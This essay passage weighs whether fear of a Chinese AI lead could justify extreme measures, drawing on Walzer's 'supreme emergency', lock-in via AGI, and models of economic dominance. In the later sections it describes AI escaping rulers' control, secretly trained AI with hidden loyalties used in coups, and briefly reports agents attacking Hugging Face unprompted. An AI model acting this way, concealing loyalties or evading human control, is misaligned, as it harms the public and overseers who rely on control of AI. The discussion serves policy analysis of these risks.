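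Scholars disagree about how much China wants. Rush Doshi argues in *The Long Game* (2021), largely from Communist Party texts, that China has a long-term strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, examines some 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concludes that China's aims are limited and mostly concern its borders, sovereignty and trade. Speeches are weak evidence of secret plans, but Hitler published his main aims years before he took power, and China's leaders have announced no comparable aim of conquering distant countries.

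As for present aggression, China fought its last full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Since then it has clashed with Indian troops, harassed Philippine ships and put heavy military pressure on Taiwan. This behaviour is dangerous and could lead to war, but Germany in 1940 had already overrun most of western Europe. China does have great power, including nuclear weapons, though it is behind in AI.

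### Whether AI would carry repression outward

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear, behind much of the case for racing, that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate the world, abolish free elections and spread its abuses everywhere. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that China's leaders view AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop." That is an exaggeration, since China also uses AI in factories and hospitals, but the argument can be made more carefully.

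Repression on Xinjiang's scale takes a great deal of labour. According to OHCHR, the Chinese government says it has paired some 1.1 million officials with local families since 2016, and many stay in the families' homes. That is about one official for every 23 people in the region. At the same ratio, controlling the United States would take more than 14 million officials. China could hardly spare that many, and most would need to speak English.

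AI could do much of this work. Police in Xinjiang already use a computer system that gathers data on residents and flags behaviour such as contacting people abroad. A far better system might read every message, listen to every call and answer in any language. Beijing would not need a Nazi-style ideology to use such a system on foreigners. It might start with exiles, then target the newspapers that print their stories and the governments that protect them, and regard each step as self-defence. On this view, evidence that China's aims are limited is not very reassuring, because a government's aims can grow when they become easier to pursue.

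This is the best argument for taking the comparison seriously, and China's current conduct doesn't refute it. But repression takes more than surveillance. Someone also has to arrest, detain and punish people, and American police would not do this for China unless it had already conquered or coerced the United States. The argument therefore assumes that China would have overwhelming power, which an AI lead might or might not bring.

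Cruelty at home is also an unreliable guide to ambition abroad. Communist rule in China was deadliest under Mao, when tens of millions of people died in a famine his policies caused. His government took over Tibet, fought in Korea and supported revolutionaries in other countries, but it attempted nothing like Hitler's conquests. Mao's China was poor, so we can't tell what he would have done with more power. Still, his example makes it harder to infer from the repression in Xinjiang that Beijing wants to govern Europe.

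### The evil a regime is doing

Walzer considered a similar inference when he wrote about Iraq. The Bush administration argued that because Saddam Hussein had invaded his neighbours and massacred his own people, he would do so again unless somebody removed him. Walzer has no doubt that evil regimes exist, but he thinks that a state using force must respond to "the evil that they are doing", not to the evil they have done or are capable of doing. If a regime is capable of aggression or massacre but is not engaged in either, he thinks states should use other measures, such as containment.

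By this standard, other countries should respond now to what China is doing in Xinjiang, and some have. The United States bans imports from the region unless companies can show that no forced labour was involved. An attack on a Chinese AI laboratory would instead be a response to something China might do later, with AI it doesn't yet have.

A hawk could object that this maxim would have failed in the 1930s, because countries that waited for the gas chambers would have acted too late. But Walzer also counts aggression as a reason to fight, and he wants states to respond promptly to both aggression and massacre. Germany seized Czechoslovakia and invaded Poland well before it began to murder Jews systematically, so a firm response to its aggression would have come in time. The objection has more force for AI, because a rival with superintelligence might win before anyone could respond to its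 first act of aggression, though that would be a reason to worry about superintelligence in anyone's hands.

Walzer also suggests judging whether people mean a comparison with Hitler by how they go on to treat the enemy. American officials compared Saddam to Hitler in 1991 but left him in power once they had driven his army out of Kuwait, so Walzer concludes that the comparison was "propaganda and nothing more". The United States calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide, but it also trades with China, sells it some advanced chips and has set up a hotline with it. A government can have good reasons to deal with a brutal nuclear power, but it can't easily do so while believing that it faces another Hitler. In Walzer's view, a negotiated peace with Hitler was not morally imaginable.

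The comparison can do harm for the same reason. If China's leaders are seen as Nazis, an agreement on AI with them looks like appeasement, and a country may give up an alternative that Walzer would require it to try. Friends of Socialist China, a campaign site sympathetic to Beijing, makes a related complaint about the UN office's assessment, arguing that it is not a definite indictment and is likely to aggravate international conflicts. The site is right that "may constitute" is not a verdict, but OHCHR also stated without qualification that China had committed serious human rights violations. Keeping quiet about them to avoid conflict would also harm people. Governments can describe the abuses in Xinjiang accurately, and protest about them, without comparing China's leaders to Hitler.

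### Whether the doctrine needs a Nazi-like enemy

A Chinese official could ask the same four questions about the United States, which has fought far more wars than China since 1979, including the invasion of Iraq, and has more power to dominate others through AI. An American would answer that the United States does not aim to destroy or enslave other peoples and that its voters can remove its leaders. Those are good answers, and by those measures the United States does not come close to Nazi Germany. But if a dangerous amount of power is enough for a supreme emergency, even without murderous aims or present conquest, then each country can declare one because of the other.

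Waldron (2011), in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?*, warns that people who argue for a rule lose control of it once it becomes law. But in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, he reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on war are no longer viable, rather than as proposing a new rule of war. On that reading, a government could not cite the doctrine as advance permission and could only explain, in a particular crisis, why the restraints had failed.

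Waldron also asks whether a supreme emergency must threaten to destroy a whole civilisation or just one society. Walzer hesitantly accepts one society, and he says that narrower dangers count if they are "of the same kind" as Nazism. So the enemy need not share Hitler's ideology or conquer as widely, but it must threaten a people with something like what he threatened. Walzer requires an evil regime to justify bombing cities, though not to justify nuclear deterrence. A Chinese conquest of Taiwan might meet the narrower standard. Showing that China's AI would endanger the whole free world would require evidence of much wider aims than anyone has found.

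A less murderous regime could still be a danger of the same kind if no one could undo its conquests. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and gave it a constitution that guaranteed equality between men and women. Walzer defends this partly because the Japanese can now repeal it if they choose. Most conquered peoples have eventually had some chance to undo what their conquerors did. If AI took that chance away, even fairly mild foreign rule might be worse than many bloodier conquests.

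## A permanent dictatorship secured by AI

Walzer wrote about tyrannies that people could outlive or overthrow. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. A regime that had done both might never fall. Writers on AI call this lock-in, where one set of values or rulers stays in place for a very long time and nobody can undo it. Of the possible outcomes of a rival's AI lead, lock-in seems the most likely to be worse than anything in Walzer's examples.

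### Why tyrannies have ended so far

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the prospect of a lasting world dictatorship in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), well before modern AI. The worst regimes of the 20th century were fairly brief. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. In extracts from his draft, posted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan asks whether such regimes had to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

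He thinks the answer depends mostly on succession. A totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader still believes in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their belief. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, such a regime would also face no foreign army that could overthrow it or foreign example that could make its subjects restless.

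Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country is left. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than 5%, and no past totalitarian state came close to ruling the world. But Caplan also warned that any technology that solved the problem of succession would be very dangerous, and AI might solve it.

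### How AI could keep a regime in power

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do it. The mechanism has four parts:

1. **Storing the values.** A written constitution is vague, and later judges reinterpret it. An AGI that had learned a ruler's values in detail could apply them to cases the ruler never imagined. The regime could keep several copies of this AGI, compare them regularly and repair any that differed from the majority. Suppose there are five copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular bit between comparisons. The chance that at least three copies have the same bit wrong is about one in 100 quadrillion (10 × 10⁻¹⁸), and more copies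 would make it smaller still.
2. **Replacing people who might refuse.** In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI soldiers, police and officials would not refuse if the regime had made them loyal. If their goals drifted as they learned, the regime could check them against the stored originals and restart them.
3. **Avoiding a succession.** The AGI would not age, so the ruler's death would not bring a Deng or a Gorbachev to power.
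4. **Removing outside rivals.** The institution would need enough economic and military power behind it to defeat any challenger. It could then spread its copies widely, so that no single disaster destroyed them all.

Lock-in does not have to mean dictatorship, though a dictator would clearly find it useful. The same machinery could protect a constitution that guaranteed human rights, and a regime could fix a few rules and leave everything else free to change.

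Permanence is also a matter of degree. *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the cumulative risk would reach 84% over a thousand years. A regime with the same chance of ending each century would last about 600 years on average. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a risk below about one in 14,000 per century. No institution has ever been that reliable, though a world state without wars or rivals might be much safer than today's world.

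### Irreversibility as a reason to act early

The conquest of Poland in 1795 was a disaster for the Poles, but it ended when the country regained its independence in 1918. A supporter of the emergency claim can argue that a conquest secured by AI would never end. Every later generation would bear the loss, and nobody could correct the mistake of allowing it. On this view, a threatened country should be willing to act sooner, and on weaker evidence, than Walzer's standard would have required in 1940.

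This argument is right that the danger is serious. In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer writes that a community whose way of life may end faces a loss greater than any we can imagine, except the destruction of humanity. A permanent world dictatorship could inflict that loss on every community at once, so it would be among the gravest dangers by his standard. Foreign interference in a country's elections might meet the seriousness condition if it could never end, though twenty years of it might not.

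The argument is much weaker on when a state may act. Walzer called a Nazi triumph an "immeasurable evil" without assuming that Nazi rule would last forever, and he still required the danger to be close before Britain could bomb cities. To claim that a large enough loss justifies acting against a distant danger is to abandon his imminence condition.

The last chance to prevent an irreversible harm comes before the harm, as with a rabies vaccine, but that chance may still be years away. Before its rule became permanent, a rival state would have to overtake the leading country, dominate everyone else, and replace the people its power depends on. Other countries could resist at each stage. If all the stages took only a few weeks, that speed, rather than the permanence of the rule, would make the case for early action much stronger.

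Irreversibility also counts against the forbidden measures. If the forecast proved wrong, the deaths caused by a raid on a laboratory could not be undone. A nuclear war, or an AI that escaped human control because its builders rushed, might be as permanent as any dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Someone who fears irreversible mistakes should be especially reluctant to accept that risk.

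### Tiny chances of endless harm

Some people would set Walzer's conditions aside and multiply the size of the harm by its probability. In an example from Huemer (2020), humanity lasts another million years, with about 8 billion people alive at a time and 80-year lives, which gives 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

A permanent dictatorship would not prevent those lives, but someone who thought it would ruin them could use the same figure. With 100 trillion lives at stake, killing 1,000 civilians would be justified if it reduced the chance of such a dictatorship by just over one in 100 billion. If humanity might last a thousand times longer, a reduction of just over one in 100 trillion would be enough. By this reasoning, if the number of lives at stake has no upper limit, any crime can be justified by any chance,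 however small, that it would prevent the dictatorship.

Nobody can estimate a chance as small as one in 100 billion, or even tell whether a raid would raise or lower it. The raid might start a war that brings some other dictator to power.

Philosophers have proposed several limits on this reasoning. One is to ignore any probability below a certain level. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million threat to his own life. But he also calculated that, at $10 million per life, removing such a risk from seven billion people would be worth $70 billion. That sum is a good reason not to ignore small risks when money alone can remove them. Another problem with a cutoff is that a government could ignore each of many small risks that add up to a large one.

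A second proposal is to cap the badness assigned to any outcome. This stops the stakes from growing without limit, but near the cap even a billion extra victims count for almost nothing. A third is to demand more evidence for larger claims, so that a person cannot win an argument just by raising the number of future lives at stake. This is sensible, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough.

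None of these proposals removes the difficulty entirely. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every theory for comparing risky choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It recommends giving up a certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better.
- It permits giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
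- It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Walzer lets a government worry about a small chance of disaster and spend money on preventing it, but not kill people because of it. In some extremely unlikely case, this rule could forbid the one act that would have saved the world. That seems less bad than letting every frightened government use the far future to justify killing.

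A defender could fairly object that the chance of lock-in is not tiny. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about half a percentage point per century, and AI has advanced greatly since he wrote. But his estimate covers every route to a world dictatorship, and a route that begins with a Chinese AI lead in the next few years accounts for only part of it. The probability of that route has to be judged from the steps it involves.

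### Dominating the world without attacking it

A regime cannot make its rule permanent while strong rivals remain. Nuclear deterrence is an obstacle to conquest, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a route that needs no attack. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that after AGI a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. A simple formula for this is

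Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose that one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. The formula eventually gives the leader infinite output, which no real economy can reach, but the approach to that date shows the effect. Halfway there, the leader has 67% of world output. After nine-tenths of the time it has 86%, and after 99% of the time it has 98%.

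The leading country has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that an increase in share like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%, and thinks China might also pass 50% if it led in AI. But most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

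Forethought is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so other countries would probably build much of the new machinery. The leader could probably outgrow everyone else only by making a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, including by blocking its own companies' sales. An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that people leak and copy ideas at a human pace, so copying would not keep up if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster. The reply is a good one for stolen ideas, but it is weaker for machines that AI helps foreign workers build.

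Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same problem for RAND. One economy gets a head start of 3 to 24 months in AI, and the model follows what happens over 20 years. In its simplest version, without runaway self-improvement or a shortage of hardware, the gap keeps growing if

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β measures how much a country learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in that AI increase its use. The two λ terms measure how fast gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. If β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are 0.2 a year, the product of the feedback terms (0.81) far exceeds the product of the λ terms (0.04), so a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance even without explosive self-improvement in AI. If the feedback is much weaker, the lead fades.

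In Sytsma's simulations, the follower caught up in only 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62% of runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. Sytsma deliberately used a very wide range of assumptions, many without precedent, so these shares are not probabilities. But they show that a runaway lead is not just a product of one extreme assumption. He also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, which is a good argument for investing early.

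### Keeping control of the AI

To secure a permanent dictatorship, rulers would need both dominance and control of the AI on which their power depended. *AGI and Lock-In* and Sytsma both assume that rulers could control the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies this assumption as the main point that separates people who expect one country to dominate from those who expect human extinction. If the assumption is wrong, the AI might preserve its own goals forever instead of the rulers'.

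A ruler who dismissed human soldiers and officials would also lose the people most able to stop an AI that disobeyed. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report, makes this point about anyone who uses AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI when it could most easily take over. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, so a careful dictator would have reason to hesitate. But dictators are not always careful, and if one went ahead, everyone else would still be in danger.

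### Who might do it

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that an AI company's leaders, a head of state or military officials could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today's dictators need people to fight and govern for them, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. A leader could replace those people with AI loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train an AI to serve him, and its loyalty might stay hidden even after the government started using it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup and develop weapons.

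The report suggests that the best route to taking over the world may be a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI, because the winner would inherit the lead. Qureshi reports Hadshar's fear that, even without a coup, elections, courts and strikes could continue but no longer constrain an elite with vast numbers of AI workers. Rendall and colleagues accept that Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

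Lock-in is more likely if China leads than if the United States does. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press, and faces no national elections. Someone plotting to seize power in the United States would have to overcome independent judges, state governments, Congress and officers who swear an oath to the Constitution. Forethought also thinks that deliberately outgrowing every other country would conflict with American values. But many of the American safeguards depend on people being able to refuse orders, and AI could replace those people.

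The risk of a permanent dictatorship depends on how likely each country is to lead in AI as well as on its regime. Suppose that the United States has an 80% chance of leading and, if it does, a 2% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship, while China has a 20% chance of leading and a 6% chance of the same outcome. The total risk is then 2.8%, with 1.6 points coming from the United States and 1.2 from China. Hindering China enough to raise the American chance of leading to 90% would reduce the total by 0.4 points. Domestic safeguards that halved the American risk would reduce it by 0.8 points, without harming anyone abroad. If the chances of permanent dictatorship were instead 1% under American leadership and 20% under Chinese leadership, hindering China would reduce the total by 1.9 points and the safeguards by only 0.4. Which policy reduces the risk more therefore depends on how much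 the two regimes differ, and nobody has measured that.

Caplan was especially worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Fear of a permanent Chinese dictatorship could create a similar danger if it led a country to take control of all advanced AI, because that country would have removed the outside rivals that make a permanent dictatorship difficult.

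### Evidence that would change the odds

| What lock-in needs | Evidence that would raise the probability | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting lead | Followers stop catching up, and the leader's gains from using AI keep growing | Followers keep matching the leader within months |
| Worldwide dominance | One bloc passes half of world output and stops its technology from spreading | Several countries keep strong AI and secure nuclear forces |
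| Control of the AI | AI reliably obeys one person, even when the orders are illegal | AI often evades control, or reliably refuses illegal orders |
| No need for people | AI replaces soldiers, police and officials | Laws require human approval for force, and outsiders can inspect government AI |

By late 2026 the evidence on the first two is fairly reassuring. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and still need human soldiers and police. American chip controls are meant to slow the spread of AI, but they fall far short of what Forethought thinks a country would need to do to outgrow the rest of the world.

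Evidence about whether AI can be controlled is harder to interpret, because a reliable method of making AI obedient would make humanity less likely to lose control of AI but would also make a permanent dictatorship easier. Whether the method made the world safer would depend on whom the AI obeyed and which orders it would refuse. Outside inspectors could test some of this by asking a government's AI to help with an illegal seizure of power, though the test might not detect a well-hidden loyalty.
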